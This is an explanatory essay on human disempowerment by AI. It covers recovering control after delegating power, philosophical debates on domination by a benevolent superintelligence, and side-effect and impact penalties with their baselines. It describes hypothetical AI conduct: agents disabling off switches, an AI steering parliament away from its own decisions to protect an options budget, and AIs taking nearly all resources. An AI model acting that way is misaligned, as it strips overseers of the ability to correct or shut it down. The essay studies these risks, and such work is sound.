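Britain is an example of a country recovering authority it had delegated. When it joined the European Economic Community in 1973, it handed over its trade policy, and officials in Brussels negotiated on its behalf for more than forty years. By the time voters chose to leave the European Union in June 2016, few British civil servants had ever negotiated a trade agreement.

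The government set up a trade department within weeks and hired Crawford Falconer, an experienced negotiator from New Zealand, as its chief adviser. It kept trade going by copying most of the EU's existing agreements. Britain regained full legal power over most of its trade policy at the end of 2020, and its first wholly new trade deals outside Europe, with Australia and New Zealand, took effect in May 2023. People still dispute whether leaving was worthwhile, and Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods, but 43 years of delegation did not make Britain's loss of control permanent.

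When Britain took back control of its trade policy from the EU, it had advantages that people might lack after handing power to an AI. Campaigners had never stopped asking for the power back, and an EU treaty set out how a member could leave. Britain could also hire trade negotiators from countries that had kept the skill, such as New Zealand. If AI systems ran trade policy everywhere, no country would have negotiators to hire. Even with these advantages, nearly seven years passed between the vote to leave and Britain's first new deals outside Europe. Trade was also only one area of policy, and the other side negotiated at human speed.

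### Control without running things

People may not need to take back the work at all. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control at a lower level and still have it at a higher one. They also argue that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. A parliament that knows nothing about drug contracts would still be in control if it could decide that voters should have care near home and reliably get that result.

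This makes recovery much easier to imagine. Parliament would only need the power to change the main goals, and officials would not have to relearn everything the AI does. Patients have this sort of control over surgeons, and elected ministers have it over engineers.

Chin and colleagues' full definition also requires that the goals not be "a foregone conclusion". If the AI would have reopened the rural hospitals anyway, parliament's vote to reopen them isn't evidence of who is in control. A better test would be a vote for something the AI advised against. Parliament has indirect control if the less efficient hospitals then open and stay open. If members always give way to the AI's advice before the vote, nobody will find out whether parliament has that control.

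Indirect control also depends on somebody turning broad goals into detailed plans. Chin and colleagues say one way to lose control is to become unable to reset operational goals and for that inability to spread to other levels. In the invented health service, only the AI knows what reopening a hospital would disrupt. Parliament can steer the service through the AI as long as the AI is honest and understands what members want. But without an independent way to check, members could not easily tell whether the AI's plan matched what they wanted.

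### Is permanent loss the default?

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that a permanent loss of control is the likely outcome if present AI development soon leads to AGI. He does not expect people to suffer, because a superintelligence that cared even slightly about humanity could keep it flourishing using a tiny fraction of the available resources. He compares this to how people probably wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

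An AI that cares so little about people has little reason to share more than that. Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and he expects AI systems to take nearly all of them. Because matter is finite, people and their descendants could then never grow to match the strongest AIs. If the AIs also kept their values from drifting, the arrangement would last indefinitely.

One commenter replies that this outcome needs a delicate balance, because AIs that cared a little less about people would let them die out, and AIs that cared a little more would share real power. Another doubts that people would get even a small share, since billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who wants money. Someone in the same discussion replies that philanthropy is common, and that humanity as a whole would be harder to overlook than any one person in need.

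The argument is much weaker for a fully benevolent AI because it assumes the AI cares only slightly. Nesov also measures disempowerment mainly by humanity's share of resources. People with a millionth of the galaxies could still govern themselves completely, and he accepts that a superintelligence could let weaker minds make their own decisions. But these people would have little influence over civilisation's long-term course, which is what Sienicki and Sienicki's definition covers.

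Nesov's scenario comes closer to physical irreversibility than the health service does, because no later generation can recover matter that an AI has used up. Parliament can still retrain the health service's planners. A benevolent AI could therefore leave most galaxies untouched until people had decided what they wanted. Bostrom estimates that even millions of years of delay would waste only a tiny fraction of those galaxies.

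## Is it bad to be well cared for but no longer in charge?

The last step of the five-step argument is that people who permanently lose their say have lost something important, even if they live long, healthy and interesting lives. It isn't obvious that anything bad has happened to such people. In the invented country, for example, fewer infants die than before the AI redesigned the health service, and most voters probably like their doctors.

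### A kind master is still a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow defends this claim most directly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he argues that a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree however well it treated them. He relies on republicanism, a theory of freedom with roots in ancient Rome, unrelated to the American party. On the everyday view, a person is free if nobody stops them from doing what they want. Republicans object that this would make a slave free whenever his master let him do as he liked. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Philip Pettit, the theory's best-known living defender, describes the slave as completely lacking freedom, no matter how much latitude the master allows.

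The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees with Sparrow but sets out Sparrow's reasoning clearly in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). Luck's version runs roughly as follows.

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A superintelligence would dominate them even if it were friendly.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people would reject the first premise, and the second follows from the republican idea of freedom. The third depends on Pettit's definition of domination in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, which says that someone dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

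"Capacity" means that an unused power still counts. Interference is "arbitrary" if nothing forces whoever interferes to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected, as those people see them. It doesn't have to be random or unreasonable. An unpopular tax need not be arbitrary if citizens can challenge it in court and vote out the government that imposed it. "Certain choices" means that domination can be limited to one part of life. An AI that ran only the hospitals would dominate patients only in choices about their health.

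A kind AI is unlikely to interfere badly, but it still has the power to. Sparrow compares a friendly AI to a benevolent dictator who steps in only when it is good for people. His subjects can do as they like only until he changes his mind.

Sparrow also considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it, like a civil service working for a legislature. He grants that AI can often help in this way. But a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning the government must justify itself to citizens and loses power if it fails to convince them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but they presumably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so its willingness to listen would also depend on its goodwill.

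Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. This prediction is less convincing for a benevolent AI. Employees flatter a boss because flattery may work, but a benevolent AI would treat a rude patient as well as a polite one, so flattering it would gain nothing. After fifty years of such treatment, people might not feel dominated at all, and Sparrow would have to argue from their status alone.

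Sparrow's conclusion is also stronger than his premises support. Freedom is one good among several, and he allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. A benevolent AI could also reduce other kinds of domination. If it guaranteed everyone an income and a home, a worker could leave a bullying employer and a wife could leave a violent husband. Luck points out that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he had in mind, though this may have been a figure of speech. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so republicans would have to compare living under one very powerful AI with living under the many less powerful masters people have now.

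Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who shares much of Pettit's outlook, argues that the real evil is instead that some people stand below others in a social hierarchy. If he is right, it matters a lot whether an AI counts as someone a person can stand below. People who live beneath a large dam depend on it not bursting, but they don't feel inferior to it.

### Would people object to a benevolent God?

Luck objects that if people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it could interfere in their choices, as Sparrow argues, they should not want God to exist either. God could interfere in anything, and nobody could overthrow God or face God as an equal. Yet many people hope that there is a God, including some who don't believe in one. Anyone who hopes this has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

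Luck rejects the first. He thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons, rather than complete freedom. He calls this being "optimally" free and supports it by comparing two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity transform itself, people become decadent despite the AI's efforts, and they decide to protect their luxuries by attacking alien civilisations before those become a threat. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates sentient life everywhere. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people.

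He is probably right about that, but the case concerns harm to others. Almost everyone accepts that a government may stop a person from killing her neighbours, but far fewer think it may run her life because it would do so better than she does. The health-service AI is closer to this second kind of power, since voters who choose a less efficient hospital don't harm anyone outside their society.

Luck's other example, parenting, is closer. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to be able to dominate their children, because removing that power would also remove much of the care and intimacy that children need. But children grow up, and good parents prepare them to leave. Luck notes this sort of difference and doesn't claim that adults are too immature to govern themselves. The comparison supports a temporary guardian at most, so it wouldn't justify an AI whose care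 people could never outgrow.

The comparison with God is also weak because people would have to build the AI. Nobody decides whether God exists, so hoping for God imposes nothing on anyone, but a company that builds a superintelligence puts billions of people under the AI's power, including those who would have refused. A woman might live contentedly under a king who already ruled when she was born and still object if her neighbours crowned one.

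God is also good by definition in the account Luck borrows from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, where God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore always does what is best. An AI's goodness would have to be engineered, and people would have to judge from evidence whether the engineering had worked. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, because some of them may be able to bend it to their own purposes. They consider it even more problematic if people don't understand the AI, because then people can hardly know that it will dominate them only for the right reasons.

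Luck accepts much of this. He says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. His argument shows that domination need not outweigh everything else, but it gives little support for building such an AI, because that decision depends on how sure people can be beforehand that the AI will be good.

### What if the AI could not break its rules?

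Designers might try to meet Sparrow's objection by giving the AI rules it could not change. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one that cannot want to. The first still dominates people because it could harm them if it wanted to, so only the second would preserve their freedom. He doubts that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine unable to form certain desires would really be an agent. Luck has a good answer to the second doubt, which is that a decent person cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun but is still an agent.

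Unbreakable rules don't automatically put people in charge, though. Luck quotes a definition by Arnold and Harris (2017), on which power is arbitrary unless effective rules let the people subject to it control how its holder uses it. Suppose the AI has a permanent rule to keep a hospital within an hour's drive of every home. Patients can rely on having one nearby, but if they come to prefer fewer and better hospitals, no one, not even the AI, can change the rule.

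It therefore matters who can change the rules.

| What limits the AI | Who controls its power | Who dominates people? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own kindness | The AI | The AI |
| Rules that nobody can change | Nobody now, though the designers once did | Perhaps nobody, but people cannot correct a bad rule |
| Rules that its owner can change | The owner | The owner, through the AI |
| Rules that citizens can change and enforce | Citizens | Nobody, if minorities can also challenge the rules |

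The last arrangement resembles a constitutional democracy and would satisfy most republicans. It depends on citizens still being able to enforce the rules against a system much more capable than they are, and Sparrow doubts that they could.

Another political proposal, prompted by the danger from owners, is that liberal democracies that decide to allow AGI should aim for symbiosis instead of intent alignment. A symbiotic AGI would serve people across generations but refuse to become the tool of any particular person. Universities and constitutional courts already work somewhat like this, since both have norms that help them resist politicians. An intent-aligned AGI would obey its operators and so give them enormous power. Even if the first operators were kind, their successors might not be. This danger would last as long as the AI did, whereas the danger from an AI with bad goals would largely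 pass once engineers had learned to build one with good goals.

Symbiosis would protect people against a dictator better than obedience would, but it is less clear that it would leave them in charge. Citizens can amend a constitution, and judges retire, but nobody could overrule an AGI built to resist takeover if it failed to tell a coup from a legitimate parliament that wanted to change its rules. The AGI would also have some preferences, which people would accommodate freely in return for its help. But if it ran the hospitals and preferred people not to live in big cities, they might find it hard to refuse.

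### A life that depends on one's own choices

A person can object to an AI's care without appealing to masters and slaves. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Sen compares someone who is starving with someone who is fasting. Both go hungry, but the person fasting could eat, and Sen counts that option as part of how well her life is going. An AI that gave people excellent lives but no alternatives would leave them worse off in this respect.

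A benevolent AI could improve most of the ten central capabilities on Nussbaum's list, including health, play and a life of normal length. But the list also includes taking an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life, and she holds that a society cannot make up for a serious shortfall in one capability by providing more of another. On her view, better medicine would not compensate voters who could no longer reopen a hospital. Sen leaves the weighing of capabilities to public debate, so his approach might allow people to give up some political influence if they had debated it and chosen to. Neither view clearly requires people to direct the whole of civilisation. A citizen with real influence over her town's schools and hospitals might have enough, even if an AI managed the economy.

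Yudkowsky is concerned with the link between what people do and what happens to them. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he imagines an AI that wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that he will earn $999,750 on his own, so it gives him $250 and leaves. He seems to have earned 99.975% of the money. But if the AI had forecast that he would do nothing, it would have given him the whole million, so his work made no difference to the total. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives him a flat $1,000,000 and lets him add whatever he earns.

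| What the man would earn | Total if the AI tops him up | Total with a flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is far larger, but it interferes less, because every dollar he earns still makes him a dollar richer. Yudkowsky adds that if the AI chose the flat gift because it wanted the man to end up with exactly $1,999,750, it would be controlling him as much as before. So the man can learn little about his independence from the size of the gift. He would have to know what the AI would have done if he had acted differently.

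Parliament could apply the same test. Suppose it votes to hire 5,000 more nurses. The AI hires them, but it is aiming for a particular average waiting time, so it cuts spending elsewhere until the average is back where it was. The AI has obeyed the order, but the vote has hardly changed what patients experience.

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could help by improving the rules people live under instead of adjusting their individual lives. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to use for their own ends. Gravity, for example, has no exceptions, so people learn how it works and design aeroplanes accordingly instead of praying for them to be spared. Rules like this would preserve the link between people's choices and what happens to them, but the AI would sometimes let a person suffer when it could easily have helped. Most people would probably want exceptions for cases like a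 drowning child, and it is hard to say where the exceptions should stop.

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) considers how people could stop being needed, a loss that even good rules might not prevent. He discusses the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the spaceships and cities. Its people live for about 400 years in perfect health, but a Mind could do anything important better than they can. Yudkowsky compares them to the children in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, who fight the White Witch, although the lion Aslan defeats her. He thinks people need to be needed, and that small roles a Mind hands out to make them feel useful would not meet that need. He would keep superintelligences off people's "playing field", at least while people gradually become more intelligent. One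 commenter objects that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, since human civilisations without such guardians have repeatedly fallen to people who wanted power.

Some people go further and reject even aligned superintelligent agents, because discovery and invention would pass out of human reach. They would prefer powerful AI with no aims of its own, which people could use to extend their own thinking. People would still choose the goals, but they might lose the joy of discovery. A mathematician who could get any proof by asking for it would have much the same problem whether or not the AI had aims.

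In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In his review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as the shallower problem, since people could fill their time with friendship, sport and art. The deeper problem is that even effort for one's own sake would lose its point, because tiny robots could exercise a person's body while she slept and a machine could edit new knowledge into her brain.

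Bostrom is still optimistic. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he says that people could create artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but doesn't put it there by hand, because using a club is part of the goal. He adds that people could enjoy far greater pleasure and beauty. Hammerton notes that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory these lives would still lack some meaning, since a meaningful life has to produce something of value and nobody's efforts would be necessary for that. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. As Hammerton points out, Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh these goods against one another, so he hasn't shown that the pleasures would make up for the lost meaning.

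But achievement and control are different. An heir may control a fortune and achieve nothing, and a novelist may write a masterpiece under a dictatorship. An AGI could make most human work pointless even if parliament kept full authority over it. The arguments about meaning therefore support only part of the claim that losing one's say is bad, and they also count against some futures in which people keep their say.

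### Does a say matter only through its effects?

Some people would welcome the arrangement that Sparrow fears. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, as saying in 2015, "We want to be the family pet". Wozniak was joking, but the idea has a serious basis in welfarism, which holds that only people's welfare matters in the end. On this view, having a say is valuable only to the extent that it makes people happier or safer.

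This view is strongest where lives are at stake. A mother whose baby survives because the AI reorganised the maternity wards may not care that parliament can no longer follow the staffing plans. It would be hard to tell her the arrangement was wrong because the AI could, in theory, have treated her badly.

But welfarists disagree about what welfare is. If it consists of pleasant feelings, a contented population has lost nothing, but if it consists of getting what one wants, people who want to run their own affairs are worse off when an AI runs them, however content they feel. A benevolent AI that held the second view would have to count that loss, which is a premise of the objection about true alignment. Sen also warned against measuring welfare by satisfaction, because people who have little often learn to want little. His warning also applies to people whose wants an AI's advice has gradually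 narrowed.

Impartial utilitarians sometimes ask why human control should have special weight. If AI systems are conscious, their lives may matter as much as human lives, and a civilisation run by AI could contain just as much good. Each human generation already gives way to the next. On this view, people who insist on human control are favouring their own species.

One reply is that nobody knows whether AI systems will be conscious, or whether their lives would be good if they were. The comparison with generations is also imperfect, because parents raise their successors and spend decades sharing power with them. And a person can care about her neighbours' say in their own lives without believing that humans are worth more than other minds. But the challenge does expose a difficulty for republicans, because if an AI had interests of its own, people who kept permanent control over it would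 be its masters. Sparrow himself sees a deep tension between an AI's freedom and people's.

A more practical objection is that most people have almost no influence over the world's future now. An equal share among eight billion people would be one eight-billionth, and most people have less than that. If a benevolent AI replaced the rulers of a farmer living under a dictatorship, she would gain a great deal without losing a vote that counted.

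This is a strong point about individuals but a weaker one about groups. No single voter decides an election, yet a country that can remove its government is very different from one that cannot. Countries without that power have often won it later, so the farmer would be giving up the chance that she or her children will one day have a say. People also have more influence over a local school or village clinic than over the world, so a permanent loss at every level would take away much more than the small share of global influence most people have now.

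### Insurance against the AI's mistakes

Even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want people to keep some power, because the AI may be wrong about what is good for them. Sparrow warns that making an AI's motives permanent would increase the risk that its idea of people's interests would come to differ from their own. People who can still overrule the AI have a chance to correct the error.

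Well-meaning experts have needed this kind of correction before. In the 1960s, New York's planners wanted to build an expressway across lower Manhattan, which they expected to relieve traffic and renew the city. Residents fought the plan for years and defeated it. The planners knew far more about traffic than the residents, but gave too little weight to what the neighbourhoods meant to the people living there.

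A rough calculation shows how much this protection might be worth:

value of keeping a say = chance that the AI is seriously wrong × chance that people notice and correct it × welfare saved

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the AI has made a mistake that would eventually halve everyone's welfare, and that people would catch it one time in four. Keeping their say is then worth 0.02 × 0.25 × 50%, or 0.25% of total welfare. That would justify keeping it if slower decisions and extra human planners reduced welfare by 0.1%, but not if they reduced it by 1%. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out cases where people would wrongly overrule the AI, which make keeping their say less valuable.

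As people become more certain that the AI is good, the case for insurance weakens, but Sparrow's argument does not, because a perfectly kind master is still a master. Certainty would be hard to reach, though, since people would mostly judge the AI by results it had produced and explained to them. If they permanently gave up their power, an error that appeared only after two centuries would harm every generation that followed.

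## Can a limit be set on how much freedom an AI may remove?

People could more easily correct an AI's mistakes if the AI could never take away more than a small part of their freedom. Mitelut and colleagues want designers to build such a limit into the AI's goals. The AI would forecast how each possible action would change what people could do later, and would count any loss against that action. It would do this even if people approved of the action, because its own earlier advice might have shaped their approval.

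A reader of an online summary by Mitelut and colleagues made the familiar objection that an AI that learned human values would protect people's options anyway. The reply was that agency needs priority, because an AI that trades it off against other things will gradually reduce it. Whether a separate limit would protect agency better depends on how the limit works.

### A formula for freedom

The formula starts with goals that would be good for a person. Each goal has a value that depends on how much it would add to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Giving birth near home, for example, might be worth 10 to a woman while the local maternity ward is open all week, 8 if it closes at weekends and 0 if it shuts down. Her freedom is the total for all her goals:

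freedom = value of goal 1 + value of goal 2 + …

An AI that simply maximised this total could destroy one goal whenever it improved another by more. To discourage this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the new value of each goal by a factor U:

freedom score = U₁ × new value of goal 1 + U₂ × new value of goal 2 + …

U is 1 if the goal's value has risen or stayed the same. If the value has fallen, U is ζ (zeta), a number the designers choose. The AI adds up these scores for everyone its action might affect to get a total freedom score. It then adds the approval it expects from people and picks the action with the highest result. Mitelut and colleagues claim that the formula allows for the possibility that no economic gain could make up for a loss of agency. In their summary, they add that designers can set ζ so that no loss of options is acceptable.

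The formula can't guarantee this, because ζ multiplies whatever is left of a goal and so has no effect when nothing is left. Suppose the woman has two goals, local maternity care and quick surgery, each worth 10. The AI is considering two plans that would move staff from the maternity ward to the operating theatres.

| Plan | Local care | Quick surgery | Plain total | Score if ζ = 0.5 | Score if ζ = −100 | Plain total minus 5 per point lost |
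|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Close the ward at weekends | 8 | 13 | 21 | 17 | −787 | 11 |
| Close the ward completely | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | −29 |

With ζ at 0.5, the AI would refuse to close the ward at weekends, since that scores 17 and changing nothing scores 20. But it would close the ward completely, which scores 21. A harsher ζ makes this worse. At −100, weekend closure scores extremely low while complete closure still scores 21, so an AI that had to cut local care would score highest by ending it entirely.

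The last column shows a simple repair, penalizing the AI according to the size of the drop. Complete closure then carries a larger penalty than weekend closure, and the AI rejects both. But a big enough gain could still outweigh the loss. If closing the ward raised the value of quick surgery above 70, the AI would close it. To prevent that, designers would need a rule that forbids the loss however large the gain.

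Other parts of the formula also let gains outweigh losses. An AI that adds agency and reward together can accept less of one for more of the other, although Mitelut and colleagues describe agency as an objective that doesn't compete with reward. Adding up everyone's scores likewise lets small gains across a city outweigh a village's loss. Mitelut and colleagues suggest designers could give more weight to the people who are worst off, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed for society.

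The formula also measures only what people can do, so it does not measure the domination that worries Sparrow. An AI that could close every hospital at will but never did would get a perfect score.

### The simulation with a hard limit

Mitelut and colleagues tested a hard limit instead of the formula. In their earlier simulation, an AI's slight nudges had left a person wanting only one of four equally good options. In their fourth simulation, they stopped the AI from shifting any option's value beyond a fixed boundary, and the person's choices and values stayed more varied.

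They call this result trivial, which is fair, because the AI can't devalue an option if the program forbids it. The simulation also avoids the difficulty of measuring value. It stores the value of each option as a number, whereas a health ministry would have to work out what a village clinic is worth to thousands of people. And the description could mean a limit on each nudge or on all nudges combined, which can lead to very different results.

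### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of penalizing an AI for closing off possibilities comes from research on side effects, the damage an AI does while pursuing another goal. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase because it is on the shortest route across a room. Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave intact, so researchers looked for a general penalty for side effects.

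Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed one based on the states of the world that the AI could still bring about. A state's reachability is near 1 if the AI could get there quickly and 0 if it never could. The AI compares its present position with a baseline, the situation against which it measures its own effect:

penalty = average, over all states, of the drop in reachability from the baseline

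total reward = task reward − β × penalty

The designers choose β, which sets how heavily the penalty counts. Some earlier methods penalized the AI only for losing the ability to return to its starting state, so breaking a hundred vases drew the same penalty as breaking one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, because that puts more states out of reach.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of extra goals and asks how well it could achieve each of them if it tried:

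penalty = sum, over the extra goals, of the change in how well the AI could do, compared with doing nothing

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ how well it could do on all the goals after doing nothing

Here λ plays the same role as β, but this penalty counts gains as well as losses. In the invented figures below, each column is either a state the AI could reach or a goal it could achieve.

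| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the AI does nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the action | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Relative reachability counts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable utility preservation counts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The relative reachability penalty is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The attainable utility penalty is 1.3, which the AI divides by 3.5 to get about 0.37.

Turner and colleagues had the off switch in mind when they chose to penalise an AI for becoming more capable. If people are about to shut the AI down, disabling the switch lets it achieve far more than doing nothing would, and a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues later compared the two kinds of penalty in a simulated world with an off switch. When they measured the AI's effect against a world where it had never acted, most agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch,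 while those penalised for any change left it alone. They note that penalising every change can also discourage an AI from making improvements.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a square without causing side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. As few as five extra goals, chosen at random, were enough to prevent side effects. This suggests that an AI can preserve options people care about without knowing which ones they are. But when λ was greater than 1, the agent never finished its task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that extends this work, reports that the method scales to complex environments, although these tests are still much simpler than running a country's hospitals.

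Turner and colleagues also suggest that λ can express how strongly the designers suspect they have given the AI the wrong task. Designers who were sure their AI was benevolent might therefore set λ near zero, and people's say in their future would then lose its protection.

### Whose options?

Both penalties measure what the AI can do, so they are a poor guide to what people can do. In the invented health service, the AI could reopen a rural hospital within weeks, so closing the hospital hardly reduces the AI's reachability. Relative reachability doesn't account for Parliament being unable to reopen it without the AI. Attainable utility preservation would do somewhat better. Taking over the drug contracts would let the AI achieve more than before, so it would be penalized. But the penalty would be the same if ministers had asked the AI to take them over.

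A later idea, non-obstruction, which dates from 2020, measures people's abilities directly. An AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal in some wide set,

how well people could do with the AI on ≥ how well they could do with it off

Suppose the health service's AI raises the most people can achieve, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 60 to 95 in preventing infant deaths and from 50 to 90 in shortening waiting lists. But if people wanted care near home instead, the AI would lower the most they could achieve from 70 to 40. It would therefore obstruct that goal, even if nobody wanted this yet. By the same test, an AI that took charge and pursued exactly what people want today would obstruct most of the goals they might adopt later.

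Non-obstruction also accounts for an AI's speed better than corrigibility does. An AI might accept correction but act too fast for people to correct it. It would count as corrigible, yet it would obstruct any goal that people could no longer pursue.

The test works better for thinking about AI than for controlling it, because nobody can calculate what people would do if they held goals they don't have. Someone must also choose which goals to include, since every AI obstructs the goal of never switching on an AI. The comparison can also make a bad system look better than it is. If people were going to lose all their options anyway, an AI that took those options away would count as obstructing nothing.

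In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction and a variant of corrigibility that they call shutdown instructability. They prove that under shutdown instructability, people keep their autonomy, and the AI shuts down when it should and avoids harming its user.

Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable utility penalty for modern AI agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They note that the original requires the AI to calculate the best it could do on every extra goal, and gives designers no principled way to choose λ. In their version, several weaker systems score each proposed action, and the penalty grows as those scores move further from the scores of a cautious alternative. The method becomes stricter after each bad outcome and looser after good ones, so the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays near a target. It worked in tests on programming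 tasks and text-based games. However, it controls how often visible harm occurs, and a health service could lose its independence through a series of decisions, none of which the AI's overseers would score as harmful.

### Measured from when?

The choice of baseline can determine whether a limit works at all. Suppose that each of an AI's decisions removes 0.5% of the options people have left, and a rule forbids any decision that removes more than 1%. No decision breaks the rule, but the losses compound:

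options left after n decisions = 0.995ⁿ

| Decisions so far | Options left | With a limit of 1% per decision | With a total budget of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 21 | 90.0% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 22 | 89.6% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 100 | 60.6% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 200 | 36.7% | Allowed | Forbidden |

After 200 decisions, people have about 37% of their original options. A total budget of 10%, measured from the start, stops the AI after 21 decisions. If an AI made 2,000 decisions a month and only one in a hundred removed any options, it would use up that budget in about a month. After that, it would have to help in ways that didn't reduce people's options, or ask for a larger budget.

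The per-decision limit resembles the stepwise inaction baseline, in which the AI compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Each loss then becomes part of the baseline for measuring the next. Penalizing each loss instead of forbidding it doesn't solve the problem, because the AI would still make all 200 decisions if the benefits of each outweighed its small penalty.

A fixed starting point has a different drawback, because the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a particular square. When they measured either penalty from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been irreversible. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the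 time.

People also close off their own options. Suppose parliament merges several small hospitals on its own initiative and gives up 6% of the country's original options. If those count against the AI's 10% budget, the AI can make only 8 of its decisions instead of 21. It could protect its budget by talking parliament out of the merger or by delaying the paperwork. A limit meant to preserve people's say would give the AI a reason to interfere with their decisions. After fifty years, the AI might also be protecting options that no one wanted any more.

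The AI could instead compare the world with how it would be if the AI had never acted. It then has no reason to touch the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline can make the AI undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase kept counting as a departure from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an AI rewarded for reopening a hospital might close it again.

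| Baseline | What the AI compares its effect with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the AI began | It may prevent changes that people make themselves |
| Inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | It may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it skips its latest action | Small losses can build up without limit |

Krakovna and colleagues got the best results from the stepwise baseline, which avoided both the sushi and vase problems. But they tested it on short tasks, so they did not check whether losses would build up slowly over many years.

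Even over short periods, the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. In an off-switch example by Turner and colleagues, an AI has two moves to disable its switch before people shut it down. If it does nothing on the first move, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately seems to make little difference. The penalty for doing so is 1, but at their usual settings it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. They fixed this by having the AI forecast several steps ahead.

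Forecasting can still leave an agent with no reason to undo its own effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once open, the door would stay open by default, so the agent has no reason to shut it on the way out. To make the agent undo such effects, designers would have to bring back the incentive that made it return the vase to the belt. Krakovna suggests reducing that incentive by changing the reward. An AI rewarded only while the hospital stayed open would have less reason to close it again.

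Any baseline in which the AI does nothing has a further problem when people depend on the AI. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driverless car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats counts as no harm. Similarly, once a country's ambulances and drug supplies depend on an AI, a disaster would follow if it did nothing. Almost anything it did to people's options would look good by comparison, so the limit would be weakest when people depended on the AI most.

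A running account might avoid some of these problems. The AI would estimate the loss from each decision when it made it, add up the losses and stop at 10%. Parliament's own merger would not count, and no loss would disappear just because people had got used to it. Somebody would still have to decide who was responsible for changes that people made on the AI's advice. If patients desert a village hospital because the AI recommends a better one in the city, the AI may have caused the change even though the patients chose it.

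### Which freedoms should count?

An AI could take away people's votes and keep their number of options constant by giving them more flavours of ice cream. The basic form of relative reachability treats all states as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states and learning the weights from people, but an AI that got the weights wrong would protect the wrong things. The limit is supposed to guard against errors in the AI's view of what is good for people, so it would be weaker if it depended on that view.

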